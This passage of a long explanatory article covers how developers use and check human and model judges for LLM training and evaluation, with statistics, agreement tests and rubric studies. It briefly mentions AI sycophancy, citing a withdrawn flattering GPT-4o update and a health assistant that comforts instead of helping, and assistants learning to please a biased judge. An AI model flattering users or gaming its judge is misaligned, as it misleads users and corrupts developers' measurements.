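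The researchers also planted 2,000 faults in answers by a strong model. One kind of fault removes an essential detail. For example, a database command meant to delete only inactive users loses that condition and deletes all users. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted faults without help, 89.7% when told that something was wrong, and 95.6% when told how to fix them.

A stronger Gemini model then judged the two rewrites without seeing the user's complaint. In the real conversations where only the rewrite made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose that rewrite just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Rewrites made with feedback had relatively more changes to content and fewer to style, and the judge seems to have favored style.

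These figures also depend on a second Gemini judge, which did see the complaint and decided whether each rewrite had fixed the problem. Its decisions matched human ones well on planted faults, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations, so the 34% may partly reflect mistakes about which rewrite had worked. People did not check the comparisons, because the answers were too long and covered too many specialist subjects. The planted faults give firmer evidence. When only one version of an answer had removed the fault, the judge making the comparisons preferred it 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen3-8B.

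The paper's title goes too far, since Gemini 3 Flash found most of the planted faults by itself. But the experiment does show that a judge who lacks the user's information often can't recognise the better answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out about half of the complaints because they expressed personal preferences, which only the user could have known, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

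Paid annotators don't have this information either. An annotator who compares two letters has to guess what the tenant wants, much as a judge model does. Users' knowledge is a reason to collect feedback from them, and may even be a reason to hire fewer annotators.

Users, however, have no obligation to be careful. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and some people will click on either one to get rid of the question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from models of unequal strength and tracking how often each user picks the stronger model. If attentive people choose it with probability μ, a user whose attentiveness is η (from 0 to 1) chooses it with probability

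1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

When μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive user does so 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. The developer then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive.

Distinguishing these users takes many clicks. The share of a random clicker's choices that favour the stronger model will typically vary by about 11 percentage points either way over 20 choices, and by about 5 over 100. In its simplest form, the method also assumes that all attentive users favour the stronger model equally often. Someone who carefully and consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove their real preference along with the random clicks.

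### Votes, clicks and approval

Online votes are another source of human judgement that needs no annotators. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues asked whether models can tell which answers people will vote for. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For their main tests, they selected 900 questions with four answers each, ranging from the least to the most popular, and had four models write answers aimed at each level of popularity.

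A DeepSeek model scored every answer for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and memorable expression. The researchers trained a program to predict popularity from these scores. When trained on the models' answers, it ranked other answers by models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.947 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On real answers, the correlation was −0.073. The models' answers reflected an assumption that more explicit reasoning makes an answer more popular, but among real answers, reasoning had a weak negative link with votes and memorable expression a weak positive one.

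The DeepSeek scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 questions, so reliance on a model is a smaller problem here than in the user feedback study. Four models also ranked the real answers directly, in a test that didn't depend on the DeepSeek scores, and their correlation with the votes ranged from −0.127 to 0.182.

The models do not necessarily misjudge what people value. The researchers also showed 100 university students pairs of answers, one written by a model and one taken from the websites, and asked which they would rather like or endorse. In 60.4% of 134 pairs, most students preferred the model's answer, even though they usually recognised the other one as human. Votes also depend on how early an answer appeared, who wrote it and how prominently the website displayed it. Website votes and direct comparisons are both human judgements, and here they gave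 different results.

Users may also approve of responses that don't help them. A tenant in a dispute may give a thumbs-up to a letter that calls the landlord a thief because they enjoy reading it, although a calmer letter would be more likely to recover the deposit. The tenant rates the letter weeks before the result is known, so the developer records only the enjoyment. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about a health assistant that learns to comfort patients instead of helping them over time. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 shows that this is a practical concern. Annotators have no stake in the tenant's dispute, so they may be more likely than the tenant to notice the flattery.

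### Simulating a group of people

When a single judge doesn't show enough of how opinion varies, a developer can try to model many different people. Coyne describes a method for this called jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then chooses a jury, for instance by setting the number of seats for each demographic group, and the jurors' predicted votes determine the label. This keeps minority views that an ordinary majority label would lose. But the method needs many labels from real, identifiable annotators, and the developer still decides who sits on the jury.

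*Diverging Preferences* tried to predict only how much people would disagree. Its reward model gives each answer an average score and a spread instead of a single score, and assumes that the difference between two answers' scores follows a bell curve. In training, a difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie and a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Suppose two letters have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two letters. An ordinary reward model would give each letter a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases, so its output wouldn't show that people disagree more in the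 second.

The predictions were better than those of ordinary reward models but still poor. Given one pair that people strongly disagreed about and one they did not, the best version identified the disputed pair about 65% of the time on one dataset and about 62% on the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. The predictions may be good enough to find pairs worth showing to people, but they are a weak replacement for asking them.

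A panel of different models would probably be too uniform. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers formed two main clusters, in which time was either a river or a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from two different models were on average 71% to 82% similar, compared with 10% to 20% for unrelated answers. That experiment measured writing, not opinions, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models labelling answers also tended to agree with each other more than the study's human annotators did. A developer who polled 25 models could easily mistake their shared habits for a public consensus.

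Some earlier researchers invented users with particular tastes in particular proportions instead of using real people. This is useful for testing whether a training method can handle disagreement, but it can't show what people disagree about, because the researchers decided that in advance.

### Consulting people and letting them decide

Even a perfect simulation would leave open who should decide. If people often form their views only when asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, there may be no settled opinion to predict on a new question. People might reach one by hearing the arguments and taking responsibility for the result. Predicting their answer skips that step and gives them no chance to object or change their minds.

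Paid annotators rarely represent the public either. OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its own researchers, and academics who recruit students or crowd workers do not get a cross-section of society. How much this matters depends on what the annotators are asked to do. If a company only wants to extend its own taste in writing style, it doesn't need a representative group. If it wants to find out what might harm people, Coyne argues that it needs a varied group, because people in a particular situation may notice harms that others would miss. If it wants annotators to settle a political controversy on the public's behalf, they have to be representative, because nothing else gives them the right to decide.

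People could exercise such authority without labelling any answers. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles for the original Constitutional AI themselves. In Collective Constitutional AI (Huang et al., 2024), an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles instead. A model then applies them to as many answers as the developer likes. Such a group could decide, for example, whether an assistant should take sides on a disputed election without having to review every answer about elections.

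This is the best reply to the claim that public authority requires large numbers of human annotators, but it doesn't settle how a principle will be applied. A group might choose "be honest but kind", and the judge would still have to decide whether a blunt letter breaks that rule. In Coyne's analysis, the judge interprets the words using what it learned in training, so it may not read them as the group meant them. The group could find out only by looking at some of the judge's verdicts.

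The consultations that OpenAI has taken part in do not give the public authority to decide. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes how 1,000 demographically representative Americans proposed and ranked priorities for AI safety in June 2023. OpenAI agreed in advance "to consider and respond to the outcomes", but not to follow them. Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. The company compared the answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the behavior it intends, found that people largely agreed with it, and made some changes where they did not.

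In Coyne's terms, the people surveyed supplied evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI made the decision. That is a reasonable way to use a survey, and better than having no outside opinion. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says such mechanisms help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, which is a stronger claim than a survey can support. Coyne warns that a company can appear to pass responsibility to the public or its annotators while still making the choices itself.

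Keeping the decision inside the company has the advantage that everyone knows whom to blame when a model causes harm. That is probably enough for deciding the tone of a letter. But on questions where citizens reasonably and persistently disagree, Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the public, which neither more ordinary preference labels nor a more accurate judge model would provide.

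## Checking many model labels with a few human ones

Developers still need to check whether a judge model applies the rules as people would, whoever wrote them. Having people label all the data would make the judge pointless, so developers pay for human labels on a small part of it and compare them with the judge's. They can use the comparison to test whether the judge is good enough to replace an annotator on a given task, and to correct figures calculated from thousands of its verdicts, such as a new model's win rate.

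### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which the judge and a person give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people mark 50 of 1,000 answers as harmful. The judge also marks 50, but only 10 of those are answers that people marked. The judge and the people agree on those 10 and on the 910 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 92%, although the judge missed four out of five harmful answers. A judge that marked nothing as harmful would score 95%.

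Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each used every label as often as before but assigned it at random. Here both pass 95% of answers and mark 5%, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

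The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. If the judge and the human had each marked half of the answers as harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also handles several annotators, missing labels and ordered scales.

Kappa makes less difference for preference labels. If the developer shows two answers in random order, each position should win about half the time, so 80% raw agreement always corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Raw agreement is most misleading for rare events, such as harmful answers or invented facts.

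Numerical scores can look more precise than they are. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about meetings, describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. A comparison with human scores showed that the ten grades amounted to only three distinct levels (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so the study had its own judge use a three-point scale.

### Comparing the judge with a second person

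Because people don't always agree with each other, researchers usually ask whether a model judge agrees with people about as often as people agree among themselves. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 met that standard in 2023, and *Conversation-as-Data RAG* still cites their result as a reason to rely on judges.

Poor annotators make this standard too easy to meet. A judge that agrees with people on 62% of pairs looks impressive if the people agree with each other on only 60%, but their agreement may be low because they were careless. Copied labels can also inflate the judge's agreement rate. Even when the two rates are equal, the judge's errors may all be biased in the same direction while the people's are scattered.

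Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that high agreement doesn't guarantee a fair ranking of models either. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key for grading two better models. Both models get the same 80 right, but model A gets 5 more right and model B gets 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, right answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked right. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

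Real models' errors overlap less neatly, so a complete reversal is unlikely. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on a multiple-choice test, the ranking was badly out of order, even though the judge's own accuracy was 79%. In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. It can therefore reliably rank only models that differ by more than 30 points, and the best models often differ by two or three.

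### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, present a procedure for comparing a model with human annotators that gives a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how well the judge's label and the left-out annotator's label match those of the remaining annotators. Suppose the annotator left out is Ana, who labelled 100 items. On 70 of them, she and the judge match the others equally well. The judge matches better on 12 and Ana on 18. So the judge does at least as well as Ana on 82% of items, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 88%.

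Ana is slightly better but costs more, so the test gives the judge an allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the judge would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A t-test checks whether Ana's lead is reliably smaller than the allowance. Her lead is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.055. If Ana is an expert, her lead is 0.14 below the allowance, or about 2.6 standard errors, and the judge wins. If she is a crowd worker, it is only 0.04 below, or 0.7 standard errors, and the judge doesn't win. The judge passes the whole test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once.

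A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than every person it would replace. In the researchers' data, models failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. Experts get the largest allowance because they cost the most, but they often do the work in which mistakes are most serious. Calderon and colleagues say developers should also consider how serious mistakes would be, although their rule of thumb leaves this out.

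They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. With four worked examples added to the prompt, that rose to nine. No model passed on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons from which Zheng and colleagues had drawn some of their favourable results. This is weak evidence against those results, because most of the comparisons had labels from only two experts, so the judge and one expert could be compared with only one other person.

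Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. A developer who tested only the overall result would miss this difference.

This test, too, can be misleading when one label is very common. In one dataset, experts rated how consistent summaries were with their source and gave 89% of them the top score of 5. Most models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. The small model Mistral 7B passed because it also gave mostly 5s, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' across the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight.

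### Results for newer models

Many companies can't run the test as designed, because each of their annotators labels a different handful of items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) works with such labels. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%.

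The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, in 201 model-dataset combinations. The models passed in 35% of them with a standard prompt that asks for reasoning first. Using each model's best prompt for each dataset raised this to 47%, but that overstates their performance, because a model with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

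Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt. Every model passed at judging restaurant reviews, and none passed on four of the datasets, including those on persuasion and hate speech. High agreement among people doesn't show that a model will do well. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed with each other very well (an alpha of 0.90), but replacing one human label with a model's lowered the alpha to 0.61 at best.

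Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. On most of the datasets where people chose the better of two generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2. In simulations, even a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is 0.2 or higher. One image dataset had known answers, so they could also check the test's results against those. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

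A model can also pass overall but fail for some demographic groups. On a dataset about conversation safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three models failed among Latinx annotators. No version of the test can detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

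### Correcting the judge's average

A developer can also use a judge known to be biased, provided that people measure the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this that makes no assumptions about how good the model is.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new assistant to the old one. Call the human verdict on a comparison Y (1 if the new assistant wins, 0 if it loses) and the judge's verdict f. The average human verdict can be split into two parts:

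average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f).

The judge can estimate the first part from thousands of comparisons at little cost. The second part is the judge's bias with the sign reversed, which people can estimate by labeling a small random sample. The sum of the two estimates is correct on average, however bad the judge is, because the second cancels the judge's bias in the first.

Say the judge reports a 62% win rate on 10,000 comparisons. On another 500, people give the new assistant a win rate of 55% and the judge gives it 61%. The judge is 6 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is

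62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%.

The precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the sample, with the judge alone choosing the new assistant in 13% of cases and the people alone in 7%. Each difference Y − f is then −1, 0 or 1, and its variance is 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196. The judge's own verdicts have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. Dividing each variance by the number of comparisons behind it gives the standard error:

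√(0.196/500 + 0.236/10,000) = 0.020, or 2.0 points.

The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/500), or 2.2 points. To reach 2.0 points without a judge, the developer would need about 594 human labels, so the 10,000 judge labels saved the developer from collecting about 94 more human ones.

If this judge disagreed with people on more than about 24% of comparisons, using it would make the estimate worse. Dorner and colleagues describe a refinement that prevents this by averaging the corrected estimate with the one based only on human labels. The corrected estimate gets more weight when the judge's verdicts match people's more closely, and in this example its weight is 58%.

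| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 comparisons | 62% | 0.5 points, ignoring bias | None would correct the bias |
| 500 human labels alone | 55% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Judge with correction | 56% | 2.0 points | 594 |
| Weighted average of the two rows above | 55.6% | 1.8 points | 755 |

The judge's figure looks by far the most precise, but its usual 95% range of 61% to 63% is probably wrong. The corrected range of 52% to 60% is wide, but it still supports the conclusion that people prefer the new assistant.

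*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate. In the example, the judge recognises 87% of the new assistant's real wins and wrongly reports a win in 29% of its losses. With those error rates, a reported win rate of 62% corresponds to a true rate of (0.62 − 0.29)/(0.87 − 0.29), or about 57%. The method can also allow for a judge that is more reliable on some kinds of answer than on others.

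### The limit of twice the human labels

Once there are many judge labels, adding more hardly improves the corrected estimate. Even with an unlimited number, the weighted version in the example would be only as precise as an estimate from about 775 human labels, because the uncertainty about the judge's bias still depends on the 500 comparisons people made.

Dorner and colleagues work out how large the benefit can be. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, human labels can become more valuable by a factor of at most

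1 / (1 − ρ²).

They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge scores answers no more accurately than the evaluated model produces them. The factor is then at most 2, so a developer with 500 human labels can get at most the precision of 1,000, however many model labels it adds.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. The judge makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. In the best case, it catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 human labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge accepts every answer, so its labels add no information even though they still agree with the true scores 90% of the time.

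The proof covers scores that are either right or wrong, human labels on a random sample, and methods that are correct on average. It assumes that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time. A similar limit holds for the standard correction when the judge gives probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores. The most important condition is that the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, which is most likely when a developer is testing a model stronger than any existing judge. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from 2 to 4. For some tasks, judging may be much easier than answering, and the saving can then be even larger.

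In the win-rate example, the judge's 80% agreement is higher than the assistant's 55% win rate, so the proof's limit of 2 doesn't apply. The possible gain was still only a factor of about 1.5. Dorner and colleagues found much the same on real data. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for every model. On multiple-choice questions, it was often far below 2 and clearly exceeded it only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These judges date from 2024, but a better judge helps less if the models being tested also improve.

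The limit makes it hard to compare two good models with only a handful of human labels. Measuring a win rate near 55% to within one percentage point takes about 9,500 human labels, and a judge that doubles the value of each label still leaves about 4,750 to collect. The same mathematics applies to cheap human labels. If crowd workers often disagree with experts, their labels also need correcting against expert ones and may add just as little.

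### Conclusions that depend on the model or prompt

Without a correction, a conclusion may depend on the choice of judge or prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in social science, where researchers use models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. The name refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

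Researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses on 37 labelling tasks, including whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with labels from each of 18 models, using several prompts per model, and recorded whether the conclusion changed. The largest models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one.

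Researchers who deliberately chose the model and prompt could usually get the result they wanted. In 94% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where there was a real difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68% of cases. Careful prompt writing generally offered little protection, as the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, compared with 21% for the task.

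These figures probably overstate the danger when the difference is large, because a result counted as wrong whenever it crossed the usual threshold for significance. Nearly 70% of conclusions close to that threshold were wrong. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old now. But the same thing can easily happen in AI development. A developer who tries five judges with five prompts each has 25 win rates to choose from, and may sincerely believe the most favourable one comes from the best judge. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

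They also found that 100 human labels, used alone, gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. The design favoured human labels, because the researchers treated them as free of error and had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the expected level, but they also raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points, because an accurate margin of error is wide when the human sample is small.

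### Choosing the human sample

All these corrections first require that the items people label be chosen at random. Developers who send the hardest items to people get better training data, but they can't use those labels directly to estimate the judge's bias. Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 62%, overstating it by 15 points on the hardest tenth of comparisons and by 5 on the rest, for an average of 6. If people label only the hard ones, the developer will subtract 15 points instead of 6 and report 47% rather than 56%. Developers can still choose hard items more often if every item has some known chance of selection, because they can then weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

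The sample must also be separate from any data used to build the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the model is independent of the data used to check it. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches people on 500 comparisons will find very little bias on those 500 but more on the next 10,000. It is safer to use one set of human labels to improve the prompt and a fresh set for the correction.

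The human labels have to come from people who haven't seen a model's verdict. If annotators copied 30% of their labels from the judge, the measured bias in the example would shrink from 6 points to about 4, and the correction would be too small. Sometimes the reference labels come from a model instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge of code quality on 54 folders of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model adjusted to match those experts had scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another, and both models came from the same family.

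Finally, developers have to renew the human-labeled sample as training changes the assistant's answers. A correction measured last month may be too small now if the assistant has since learned to write more of the headings that the judge overrates. Specially trained judges may also become less reliable as newer models' answers differ from those the judges were trained on. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question directly. Developers can keep the same human-written answer key for questions with a fixed right answer, but when the task is to compare answers, people have to judge the new ones each time.

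At Lambert's $1 to $10 per label, 500 comparisons cost $500 to $5,000. Repeating the check for ten versions of an assistant costs $5,000 to $50,000. That is modest for a large company, but it could easily exceed what the company pays for the judge's labels.

### What remains in the training data

A corrected average is enough to report a win rate, but it doesn't fix the labels a model trains on. If the judge in the example disagrees with people on 20% of comparisons, about 2,000 of its 10,000 labels differ from what people would have chosen. The human sample shows that the judge favours the new assistant too often, but not in which comparisons. A reward model trained on the 10,000 labels will still learn that bias.

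The sample can still improve the training data indirectly. If people reject the judge's choice mostly when the winning answer is longer, the developer can change the judge's instructions and have it label everything again, which is cheap. If the judge does badly on one kind of request, people can label those requests instead. The developer can also adjust soft labels. Suppose that among the pairs where the judge gives one answer a probability of 0.9, people prefer that answer only 75% of the time. Replacing 0.9 with 0.75 correctly makes the reward model less confident about those pairs. But it lowers confidence equally for the pairs the judge got right and the pairs it got wrong, because only a person who looks at a particular pair can tell whether the judge got it right.

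## What developers still pay people to do

Developers seldom disclose how much of their training data comes from people, but Lambert gave a rough breakdown in 2026. He thinks synthetic data "has largely won" for demonstrations, because strong models outdo most human writers at scale. For preference labels, academic studies find that model labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human labels as an advantage over rivals. Judge models make evaluation cheap, but people still have to supply the correct answers and confirm that the judges' scores match human ones.

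### Who does what at each stage

What developers publish about themselves mostly fits this breakdown. Anthropic pioneered preference labels from models, so it has more reason than most developers to have dropped human ones. But in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic says it uses workers from data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. The card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers. Anthropic also lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Claude Opus 4.7. People and models therefore both contribute, but developers' publications don't show how many labels come from people.

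*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of one project, in which Meta taught a Llama 4 model to follow complicated instructions. Experts from the data company Surge AI wrote 1,645 test prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Training required far more rubrics than people could write, so Meta used a small set of expert examples to train one model to write rubrics, and human verdicts on answers to train another to apply them. After training, the Llama 4 model scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the test. Lambert describes the same pattern across the industry, with developers using human data to start a project and synthetic data to scale it up.

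People also still write some demonstrations. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis of the market for training data, describes contractors who design tasks, write full solutions with explanations and specify how to score other answers. Lambert's claim about demonstrations is weakest for this kind of work, because a developer can copy a stronger model's answers only if a stronger model exists. He describes a partial substitute, in which a model gets a hint it won't have in normal use and then learns to reach the same answer without it. But if no model can do a task even with hints, a person who can do it may have to write a demonstration.

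In programming, developers can often manage without annotators because programmers have already done the work for other reasons. Kourabi and Patel describe an automatic pipeline that collects finished changes from public software projects and keeps those that make at least one failing test pass. It turned 450,000 proposed changes into 21,336 training tasks. Other kinds of training need new software. Vendors build copies of websites such as DoorDash for AI agents to practise on, at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Some of the money developers spend on training data therefore goes to programmers who build practice environments rather than to people who judge answers.

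Comparisons made by people remain important in evaluating models. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the tasks, and experts grade a model by choosing the better of its work and a human professional's.

### From labelling answers to writing rubrics

Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics. An expert can spend several hours on the rubric for one prompt, and a judge model can then use it to score thousands of answers. The rubric applies to any answer to that prompt, including ones the model hasn't written yet, whereas a preference label compares two answers and becomes less useful as the model in training stops writing answers like them.

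The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weights turn those decisions into a score. Pitfalls, which are faults the answer should avoid, have negative weights. A common formula is

score = (total weight of every criterion and pitfall that applies) / (total of the positive weights).

Suppose the rubric for a letter to a landlord gives 5 points for stating the sum owed, 3 for setting a deadline and 2 for staying under 150 words, and deducts 2 for citing a law that doesn't exist. A short letter that states the sum, sets no deadline and invents a law scores

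(5 + 2 − 2) / 10 = 0.5.

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses this formula with criteria that doctors wrote. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a conversation's score can be negative if the pitfalls outweigh what the answer got right.

The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use instead awards points for avoiding each pitfall and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The letter then scores (5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. Both formulas rank the answers to a given prompt in the same order, so the choice between them probably matters little in training. The AdvancedIF test passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. The letter would fail, and so would one that met no criteria. This is reasonable for a test, but in training it would give the model no credit for partial progress.

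The rubric's weights matter more. A response loses more points for forgetting the deadline than for inventing a law, and a lawyer would probably want to reverse that order. Developers pay experts partly to make decisions like this.

### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on rubrics written by doctors with training on rubrics written by a model. The researchers trained several versions of a small Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, each with a different training signal, and tested them on 1,000 other prompts with the doctors' rubrics. For the versions trained with rubrics, GPT-4o-mini read all the criteria and gave each answer one rating from 1 to 10, which had worked better in the main experiments than adding up the weights of the criteria the answer met.

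| Training signal | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on doctors' rubrics worked about as well as training on the best model-written ones. The 1.1-point gap probably means little, since a seemingly similar run elsewhere in the paper scored 37.2%. The test should also have favoured the doctors' rubrics, because doctors wrote its criteria too. Training the model to imitate experts' answers did worst, so in this experiment experts helped much more by describing a good answer than by writing one.

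In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, almost the same as with doctors' rubrics, although it may have had slightly more training prompts. This weakens their conclusion that expert guidance is crucial, which they based on rubrics being worse when the model writing them had no reference answer. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and apparently graded the test, so some of the gains may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

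Model-written rubrics do much worse than human-written ones when two answers are hard to tell apart. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write short lists of yes-or-no criteria for 1,147 pairs of answers, looking only at the prompt. Judges picked the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with these rubrics than with model-written ones. Models tended to miss requirements that a prompt only implies, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ones. Better judging also doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant, as Lee and colleagues found with preference labels.

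Preference labels may be able to replace many human-written rubrics. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model propose criteria that separate the preferred answer from the rejected one in about 36,600 labelled pairs. They collected the criteria in a bank and learned a weight for each, and their method selects six of them for each new prompt. On the RubricBench pairs, the judge GPT-OSS-120B was right 59.0% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with the bank and 83.1% with human-written rubrics. The gap was larger on safety questions, where the judge was right 83.8% of the time with the bank and 92.5% with human-written rubrics.

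The labelled pairs came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of the RubricBench pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank may still reflect preferences particular to HelpSteer3's annotators. The method still depends on people, who choose between answers instead of writing criteria.

In professional fields, model-written and expert-written rubrics often rank answers differently. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for missing criteria and removes misleading ones. The researchers ranked eight models' answers to each task twice, once with the system's rubrics and once with experts' rubrics. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43 (1 means the same order), the highest of any method they tested.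 That figure is hard to judge without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree. Training on the system's rubrics raised a small Qwen model's score on doctors' criteria by about a fifth, but the researchers didn't train a version on doctors' rubrics for comparison. They recommend that experts always review the system's rubrics.

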